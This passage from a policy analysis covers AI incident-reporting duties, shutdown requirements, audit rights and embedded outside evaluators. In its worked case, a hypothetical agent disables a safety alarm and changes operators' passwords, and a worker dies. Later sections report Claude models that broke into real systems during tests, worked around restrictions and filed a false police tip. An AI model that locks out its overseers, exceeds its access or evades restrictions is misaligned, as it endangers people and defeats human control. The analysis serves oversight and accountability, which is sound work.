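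On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another analysis by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

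The two demands appear to conflict because the Pentagon may treat a provider as a risk if it can influence its model, but a provider that cannot stop its model would break H.R. 9917. One way to partly reconcile them is to distinguish between changing a model and stopping it. A provider might secretly alter a model so that it gave bad advice about a target, whereas a shutdown is obvious and does not change the answers already given. But even an obvious shutdown could disrupt an operation if a commander lost a planning tool in the middle of it.

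A provider may be able to stop some copies of its model but not others. Anthropic told the court that it has no kill switch for Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on its own networks. A law could require a switch for the commercial service and leave the shutdown of military copies to the military. SB 1047 took almost exactly this approach. Its shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and its requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

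H.R. 9917 has no such exception. It would require a covered company to be able to stop inference of its technology, and it does not exclude copies on classified networks. Read literally, it would oblige Anthropic to acquire the ability that the Pentagon fears and that Anthropic says it lacks. The drafters may not have intended this, and the Secretary could perhaps avoid it by redefining "covered technology". It would be safer for the bill itself to exempt copies that a government agency operates, if the agency keeps its own tested means of stopping them.

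Such an exemption would leave a smaller conflict over defence contractors and civilian agencies that use the ordinary commercial service. The provider must be able to cut off their access, and customers doing sensitive work may reasonably worry about that. But providers can do the same with nearly all software rented over the internet, including products the government buys every day. If the ability to suspend a service were enough to make its seller a supply-chain risk, H.R. 9917 would make every large American AI provider one. The government would need a further reason to single out a company, such as evidence that it was likely to misuse its control.

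Contracts and engineering could reduce even that worry. A provider and a sensitive customer could agree that both must approve any shutdown of the customer's service, unless the government issues an emergency order. The provider could then not use the switch as a bargaining tool in a dispute over acceptable uses. It would also be unable to act alone if it discovered a dangerous fault before the government did, so the customer would need someone on call at all hours to approve a shutdown within minutes.

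## Reporting an incident to authorities, customers and the public

Officials can use their powers over a dangerous model only if they know about the danger, and they will usually have to learn of it from the provider. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require providers to report certain incidents, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws contain little about notifying customers or third parties whose systems a model has damaged, although those people may need to know before officials do.

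### Who must report, and by when

The European deadlines below come from Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The American deadlines come from the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the amended RAISE Act.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
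|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The Act's confidentiality rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers that signed the Code | The same | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | None of its own, but the Act's fine still applies |
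| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers |
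| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | The same developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Depends on the authority | As for each law above |

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model did or probably did:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
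- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The five-day deadline covers events that the Act's own definition may leave out, such as the theft of a model's weights. A signatory to the Code that did not report a theft would still have to explain why it ignored a deadline it had agreed to. A provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, though the AI Office may well use the Code to judge what counts as undue delay.

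In both states every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, face the civil penalty. Even a company just over that threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to report.

### What changed in 2026

The EU delayed some of its AI Act rules in July. Most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models, including reporting, kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review, so providers of models with systemic risk get no extra time.

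An API customer that sells a high-risk system built on someone else's model has its own reporting duty under Article 73, but it is less clear when that duty starts. White & Case's lawyers point out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report on until those rules apply. Such a customer can best prepare by reading the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* summarises.

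New York rewrote its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted California's 15-day deadline and a requirement to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline and on reports based on reasonable belief, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It repeals and replaces the text she signed in December, so guides written in 2025 may describe rules that no longer exist. The new office can write further rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

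Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a provider's list of duties should include Illinois as well as California and New York.

The federal government may still override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). His executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. A House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also override them. Neither draft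 had become law by 5 December, and a provider that waits for Congress risks seeing no change before 1 January.

California and New York can each designate a future federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state's requirement. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. California would not require copies, so its emergency officials could know less than New York's about a company based in California.

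### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an agent, built on a provider's model, that runs the cooling in refrigerated warehouses. At a warehouse in the Netherlands, a leak alarm keeps interrupting the cooling, so the agent switches the alarm off. When the operators try to turn it back on, the agent changes their passwords. Ammonia escapes and a worker dies.

The provider learns all this at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 and blocks the agent's access to the model within the hour. The agent has already done the same at eleven other warehouses, some in New York State. Their alarms are still off and their operators still locked out. The model exceeds the computing threshold in both state laws, and the provider has signed the Code.

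| Deadline | Report | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 am | 24-hour notice to a suitable authority | Yes, because more workers could die |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 am | 72-hour report to New York's new office | Yes, because the model operates partly in New York and the provider has good reason to believe that loss of control caused the death |
| Saturday 6 March | Five-day report to the AI Office | Arguably, because the agent took over the operators' accounts |
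| Thursday 11 March | Ten-day report to the AI Office | Yes, because a person has died |
| Tuesday 16 March | 15-day report to Cal OES | Yes, because loss of control caused a death |

The provider should first notify whoever can evacuate the buildings. Calling the police in California would not help a worker in Rotterdam or Buffalo, and both laws call for notifying an authority appropriate to the incident. Wiley's lawyers read New York's law as requiring the 72-hour report even after a developer has told the police. California's wording is similar, so the provider should assume that it must still report to Cal OES.

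European rules set a deadline shorter than 15 days for reporting the death. The 15-day deadline would apply to the loss of the warehouse's stock if that counted as serious harm to property. It is unclear whether the five-day deadline applies, because the software company had given the agent control of the cooling system, so a lawyer could call the password changes a malfunction rather than a breach. Filing by 6 March would meet that deadline if it applies, but would leave five fewer days to investigate. If enacted, H.R. 9917 would also require a report to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

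Most of these duties depend on details that could easily have been different. If the agent had misread a temperature, nobody would have lost control of it, and neither state law covers an ordinary mistake that kills one person. Neither law defines "loss of control", so the provider's lawyers would have to decide how far an agent must depart from its instructions before the term applies. The European duty would apply either way. It would also apply to a somewhat smaller model, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. California only encourages reports about models below its threshold.

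When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose the provider knew on 22 February that its model was running the warehouse where someone had died. It strongly suspected from that day that the agent had shut the operators out, but confirmed this only on 1 March. New York's report would have been due on 25 February, four days before the provider was sure. The Code's ten days would have ended on 4 March. In California, the provider could argue that it discovered the incident on 1 March and had until 16 March to report it.

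A provider with several deadlines can simplify its reporting by working to the earliest one. California and New York require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The provider would know all four by the evening of 1 March, so it could send both state reports with the 24-hour notice.

The European process takes much longer. If the provider files its first report on 11 March, it must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so the first two are due by 8 April and 6 May. Under the Code, an incident is resolved only when the provider has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the wider risk, so blocking the agent is not enough. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. It must keep the documents for at least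 five years.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission published its form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The form has nine items, but providers need to complete only the first seven for the first report. The right-hand column shows how the provider in the warehouse case might start filling it in.

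| Item | What the form asks for | Entry in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start and end dates, or the best estimate | 28 February 2027, when the agent switched off the alarm; not yet over |
| 2 | The harm and who suffered it | One worker dead; staff at eleven other sites at risk |
| 3 | The chain of events | Alarm interrupted cooling; agent disabled it and changed passwords; ammonia leaked |
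| 4 | The model involved | Exact version, and the platform that served it |
| 5 | The material that shows the model's involvement | Provider's API records, customer's agent logs, warehouse alarm records |
| 6 | What the provider has done or will do | Blocked the agent on 1 March; warned customers and sites |
| 7 | What the provider recommends the authorities do | Inspect other sites where this agent can control alarms |
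| 8 | Root cause analysis | Not yet known |
| 9 | Connected patterns, such as near misses | Two earlier cases in which the agent muted an alarm and nobody was hurt |

The first two items are simple, except that an incident may start before the harm occurs. Here the agent may have been muting alarms for weeks before the harm. A provider can give its best estimate and correct it later.

The chain of events includes indirect causes, so the provider should mention that the software company gave its agent control of a safety alarm. The provider also benefits from spreading the blame, so an official should ask the software company for its own account. For the fourth item, a product name is too vague, since several versions with different safeguards may share it.

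In item 5, the provider describes its evidence, so the first report need not include thousands of pages of logs with workers' names, though someone must still preserve those logs. Item 6 should separate completed actions from planned ones, because a hurried reader may take "we are contacting all sites" to mean that every site already knows.

The seventh item is unusual because regulators seldom ask a company what officials should do. The question makes sense because in the first days after an incident the provider may be the only one who understands how the agent works, but a provider will seldom recommend that officials withdraw its own model.

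The root cause analysis is the hardest part. It has to cover the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. If the software company had zero data retention, the provider may have none of the inputs and will need the company's cooperation. Item 9 is also difficult, because reporting two muted alarms in January would help explain the death but also lead people to ask why nobody acted on them. A provider that never records near misses avoids that question but learns nothing from them, so officials have good reason to ask how a provider looks for near misses.

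The Code lets a provider leave gaps as long as it records them. The lawyers at act legal add that they would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since reports are due in several stages. The draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has this field, along with separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. A provider could put the same details at the top of any report so that an official can quickly see how long each stage took.

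### Customers, third parties and the public

The people at the eleven warehouses cannot wait for a form to reach Brussels. Their first need is an instruction, and the explanation can follow. The provider might send its customers something like this:

> An agent using our model has disabled safety alarms in refrigerated warehouses and locked out their operators. One person has died. If you use this agent, clear the building, call the emergency services and do not rely on its alarm readings. We have blocked the agent's access to the model, but this does not turn the alarms back on. We do not yet know why it ignored the operators. Our next update is at 1 pm UTC.

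A fuller notice would list the affected model versions and platforms, the times of the affected requests, the available substitute and someone to call. It should also include request identifiers, because the customer may need to search its logs and make its own reports. If the incident exposed personal data, for example, EU data protection law normally gives the customer 72 hours to tell its regulator, and a provider that processes the data for the customer must tell the customer without undue delay.

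On some platforms the cloud host holds the customer contracts, so the provider may not know who the customers are and must ask the host to notify them. The notice then has to pass down the chain of contracts, which for the claims assistant ends with the insurance firm's clerks. A provider can reduce the delay by collecting an emergency contact from each customer beforehand, since an alert sent to the billing contact may sit unread all weekend.

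Providers also need to receive reports of incidents, because their customers may learn of a problem first. Signatories of the Code agree to tell customers, users and others how to report incidents to them, and to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

Third parties have no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it. If a model has broken into a company's systems, that company needs the times, the network addresses the model used, the accounts and credentials involved, and the location of anything it left behind. It also needs the name of an engineer who will answer questions. The provider should send this as soon as it has good reason to suspect its own model, because a stolen password may stay in use if it says nothing, and checking a false alarm takes the recipient only a few hours.

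The provider cannot contact some of the people affected, such as those who read the dangerous dose given by the hypothetical health chatbot. The chatbot's operator would need to tell them that the answer was wrong, what the correct dose is and when to see a doctor, rather than only apologize for "degraded response quality".

A public statement is necessary when the provider cannot contact everyone at risk, or when other companies might have the same problem. The provider should explain what happened, who may be affected, what they should do and what it still does not know. It can leave out details of how an attack works until the weakness is repaired. If a worker has died, the provider should make sure the family has been told before it publishes the statement.

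### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although American law probably did not require it to report them. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

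In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so without deception or an injury, there was apparently nothing to report under SB 53. In Europe, a break-in might fall under the Code's five-day deadline, if the Act covers incidents during tests at all.

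On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

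In one of these cases, from July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had a point even though the tip did no apparent damage. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives to an innocent person's home, and for two months nobody at the police department would have known that a machine wrote it. None of the deadlines in the first table would have helped, because the event was far too minor to meet any of the definitions, and none of the laws requires a provider to tell a website's owner that the provider's model has misused the site.

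The delay also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines generally. The American deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, and the Code's run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time. Officials could reduce the advantage of not looking for incidents by requiring each report to state when the event happened and when the provider found it, and by asking about long gaps between the two.

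A provider could shorten the gap itself by having staff log every form, email and upload sent by models under test and check them daily, since these models need to send very few messages to the outside world. Cutting off the models' internet access, as Anthropic did, is more reliable but rules out tests that need live websites.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing, since a company that expects only criticism for its openness may publish less. But voluntary disclosure lets the company choose which incidents to disclose, when to disclose them and how to describe them.

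### Speed and accuracy

New York requires developers to report suspected critical safety incidents, whereas California's rule, as Route Fifty describes it, requires them to report only confirmed ones. Suppose a developer has ten events in a year that each look like a critical safety incident within a day, and ten days of investigating each one shows that six are real. New York's office would receive ten reports, four of them false alarms, each within about four days of the event. Cal OES would receive six correct reports, each up to 25 days after the event.

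For an ongoing incident, New York's rule is clearly better. Hearing of the other six incidents up to three weeks earlier is worth four unnecessary forms with four questions each. This would change if the definition also covered minor events, because an office that received thousands of doubtful reports might overlook a serious one. A short deadline works best with a high severity threshold, as in New York's rule.

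Early reports will contain mistakes, and some could be harmful. If a provider wrongly blames a faulty software update, other companies may remove that update and believe they are safe. Providers can limit the harm by separating what staff have observed from what they infer, and by correcting the report promptly. The European rules are stronger on corrections because the Code requires regular updates. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, so it could leave a wrong explanation on file indefinitely.

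Providers should not delay a report for fear of being punished for an honest mistake. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A provider that clearly labels its suspicions as suspicions therefore faces little risk under that rule.

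### Confidential and public reports

All three systems keep individual reports out of public view. A company will describe a weakness in more detail if its competitors and would-be attackers cannot read the report. Confidentiality also protects victims. But another provider with the same weakness may not learn about it until it has an incident of its own.

Some other officials may see the reports. Cal OES and California's attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents wider access to the reports as an advantage over California's law, but that wider access is for officials, not the public.

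Sharing reports with a prosecutor makes it easier to punish a negligent company, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to disclose as little as the law permits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing such a system. A system meant for learning will need different rules from one meant for enforcement. American aviation partly separates learning from enforcement by letting pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which neither licenses nor fines them. These laws create no equivalent for AI, and near misses are the easiest events for a provider to keep to itself.

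A sensible compromise is for the provider to report to the authorities within days and publish a summary within weeks, once it has repaired the immediate weakness. The summary can omit names and attack details but should contain enough information for another provider to test its own models. If the provider thinks even this summary is too dangerous to publish, the authorities could decide, because the provider has an obvious interest in keeping the incident quiet.

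### What is known about the first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lets developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also use it to send summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, normally every three months.

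There appears to be no public count of the incident reports that California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has received. From 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual report, but only with anonymised and combined information. If it has received only a few reports, such as three from two companies, it may be unable to publish much without identifying the companies. New York's first such report is not due until 2028.

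The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, the most thorough study of SB 53 so far, in November 2026. The study calls the law a critical first step, and its summary lists work California still has to do, including ensuring that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". This recommendation is about how to run the system and does not establish that any company has concealed a reportable incident. The study's approach is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check them.

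A low number of reports would be hard to interpret. In November, the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But SB 53's definition probably excludes most of them, so even honest companies might have reported hardly any. The state's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting. The most useful expansion would cover a model's unauthorised access to outside systems, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

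Other companies may have kept quiet about incidents that the law covers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These can work, as the Guardian's investigation of Microsoft's Israeli customer did, but they are more likely to uncover incidents with witnesses outside the company.

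Rishi Bommasani, who belongs to a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency, told CalMatters (2025) that before the law took effect, only three of the 13 companies the group had studied regularly carried out incident reports. A survey the month before his comments found that OpenAI had described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but it found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). A company may still have a good procedure that it keeps private, or may not follow a plan it has published.

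Cal OES can receive incident reports from both developers and the public, so it could estimate how many incidents neither group reports. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, the public reports 15, and six appear on both lists. The public then reported six of the developers' 20 incidents, or 30%. If the public reports the same share of all incidents, its 15 reports imply a total of 15 / 0.3, or 50. The two lists together contain 29 different incidents, so 21 would be unreported.

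The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but a developer is more likely to report an incident that outsiders already know about, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The method would also be useless with only a handful of reports. Still, publishing the size of both lists and of the overlap would give the legislature a minimum number of incidents without naming any company.

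## Audit rights between providers, customers and outside assessors

An incident report contains what the provider noticed and decided to write down. An audit right lets someone else examine the records behind it. Customers, providers and independent assessors can all have audit rights, usually under a contract, and each tends to see different things.

| Who checks whom | Usual source of the right | What the check can find | What it usually misses |
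|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks provider | Privacy terms in the service contract | Whether the provider protects and deletes personal data as promised | Why the model gave a harmful answer |
| Provider checks customer | Commercial terms and usage policy | Who the customer is and what it built with the model | What people did with the model's answers |
| Independent assessor checks provider | A separate agreement with the provider | Whether safety tests and monitoring work | Anything outside the agreed scope |

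### Certificates in place of inspection

A customer's right to audit its provider comes mainly from privacy law. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for another must allow audits, including inspections, and help with them. Providers include this right in a data processing addendum, an annex to the main contract, but limit it there.

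OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) allows inspections only to the extent that data protection law requires them. Where the law permits, OpenAI "may instead make available to Customer a summary of the Audit Reports", so a customer that asks for an inspection may receive a summary of one that someone else carried out. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* goes further and counts reading Google's certificates and reports as one way for a customer to conduct an audit.

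The terms for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres in the EU, provide for a yearly audit by outside professionals "at AWS's selection and expense" (AWS, 2025). Under a standard AWS clause in Law Insider's contract collection, the customer exercises its own audit right by instructing AWS to carry out that same audit. The customer can ask for something different and can end the contract if AWS refuses.

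Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is more generous. Anthropic offers certificates and reports first, but a customer may also send its own auditor.

| Company | When the customer can inspect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When data protection law requires it | Once a year, at the customer's expense |
| Anthropic | On written request, after both sides agree on the scope | Normally once in 12 months; the customer usually pays Anthropic's costs too |
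| Google Cloud | When privacy law requires it | Google may charge a fee and reject the auditor |
| AWS | By default, only through AWS's own audit | AWS chooses the auditor |

In three of these four contracts, documents or the seller's own audit can replace the customer's inspection, at least where the law allows. The documents are usually SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A "Type II" report covers how those controls worked over several months. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, and its certificate shows that a company has policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews for AI risks. Anthropic has both, according to stackposture (2026), a site that tracks vendors' security documents.

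A provider could hold both and still serve a model that gives dangerous medical advice, because neither requires the auditor to ask the model a medical question. The inspection rights have the same gap because all four addenda concern data handling, and a chatbot can handle a patient's data properly while telling her to stop taking a vital medicine.

The contracts also restrict how customers can use what they learn from an audit. Under OpenAI's addendum, audit results are OpenAI's confidential information. Anthropic's customers may use audit results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is following its own addendum. A hospital that found a serious weakness could fix its own arrangements but might breach its contract by warning other hospitals.

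Providers have a practical reason to prefer certificates. If 10,000 business customers each sent an auditor for two days a year, the provider would host about 80 auditors on an average working day. A professional auditor who spends weeks on the security controls will probably also find more than a hospital's only IT officer would in two days. Certificates are a reasonable way to answer general questions about security, but a poor way to answer questions about a single event.

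### What banks and insurers must obtain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can copy relevant documents on site, the supplier must cooperate fully, and other contract terms may not limit these rights.

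Article 30 also requires the supplier to help when a technology incident affects its service, free or at a price set in advance. Without such a term, the supplier could set the price during the incident, when the customer most needs help.

Under DORA, a firm and its supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Supplementary EU rules let firms share audits and use certificates, but a firm may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for a critical function. Under the standard AI contracts, a customer might never get anything other than certificates.

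Suppose the insurer that uses the claims assistant is European and treats claims handling as a critical function. Its contract is with the software company, which can give the insurer access to its own records but not to the provider's systems. The software company would need matching audit rights from the cloud host and the provider, whose standard data terms do not grant them. A large bank can negotiate for those rights, but a software company with twelve employees may have to choose a supplier that already offers them.

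### Information duties in the AI Act

The AI Act gives companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems a right to information about the model, but not a right to inspect it. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give them documentation that describes its abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

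This documentation helps a software company choose a model and test its product. It is less useful after an incident, because it describes the model in general and does not record what happened at a particular time. The duty also lets the provider protect its trade secrets.

Article 25 is potentially more useful because it requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must investigate serious incidents, so it can argue that its agreement with the model provider has to include logs and a named engineer. But the article does not list these items, and a provider could offer less.

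Article 25 is in the part of the Act that the EU delayed in July, so it applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027. Three-year contracts signed now will still be in force then, so companies could include the terms Article 25 requires, or at least a right to renegotiate.

### When the provider checks the customer

Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, but this duty does not let Anthropic enter their offices or search their systems. If a customer refuses to answer, Anthropic's leverage is its ability to cut off the service. It can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. Ending the contract for a serious breach requires 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach.

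A provider may have very little to check when customers use its model through a cloud host. The March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud gave Anthropic usage data, such as the volume of requests, but no prompts or outputs (Anthropic, 2024). A copy of the terms for Bedrock has the same arrangement (Anthropic). A provider with only usage data might notice that a customer's traffic had tripled but not be able to tell whether a successful product or fraud was the cause. Anthropic has since required more access to content for its most capable models.

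An insurer's records should show details that the provider cannot see in its traffic, for example whether a qualified person reviewed each refusal. The provider can check a random sample instead of every record. If the insurer skipped the review in 3% of refusals, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. The provider must choose the sample, because the insurer could select only files that comply.

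A customer may have legitimate reasons to resist an audit by the provider. Claims files contain medical details, and the provider may sell a product that competes with the customer's. An independent auditor could read the files and tell the provider only how many lacked a review.

There is no well-known public case of an AI provider using a contract clause to demand a customer's records. With the Israeli military unit, Microsoft relied on its own business records. Providers may make such requests privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether these clauses have much effect beyond justifying a suspension.

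### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

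Anthropic started in October with METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, a point Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

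OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that the assessors have described in most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
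|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions of sensitive information | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
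| What the assessor may reveal about those limits | Whether a finding depended on redacted evidence | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |

The OpenAI pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

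OpenAI has a sensible reason for giving assessors only what each assessment needs. Someone who tests monitoring software has no obvious need for salary records. But a company that sets the scope also decides what goes unexamined. Transluce's right to publish a list of refused requests is a good partial remedy, because readers can see where the gaps are.

The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was such a model. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal-only model, it could not publish the finding. The finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's complete report. That committee can put pressure on OpenAI's executives, but other companies whose systems the model might attack would not be told.

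Apollo Research accepted another unusual condition, which bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that nobody read the monitor's alerts for most of August, Apollo would need to find the unread alerts or get OpenAI's confirmation. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over facts that rarely appear in documents. Apollo may still tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

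METR and Goodfire will carry out the other two assessments at OpenAI. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

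### What the first results show

METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An assessor that needed Anthropic's approval to publish might have found it harder to report that second judgement.

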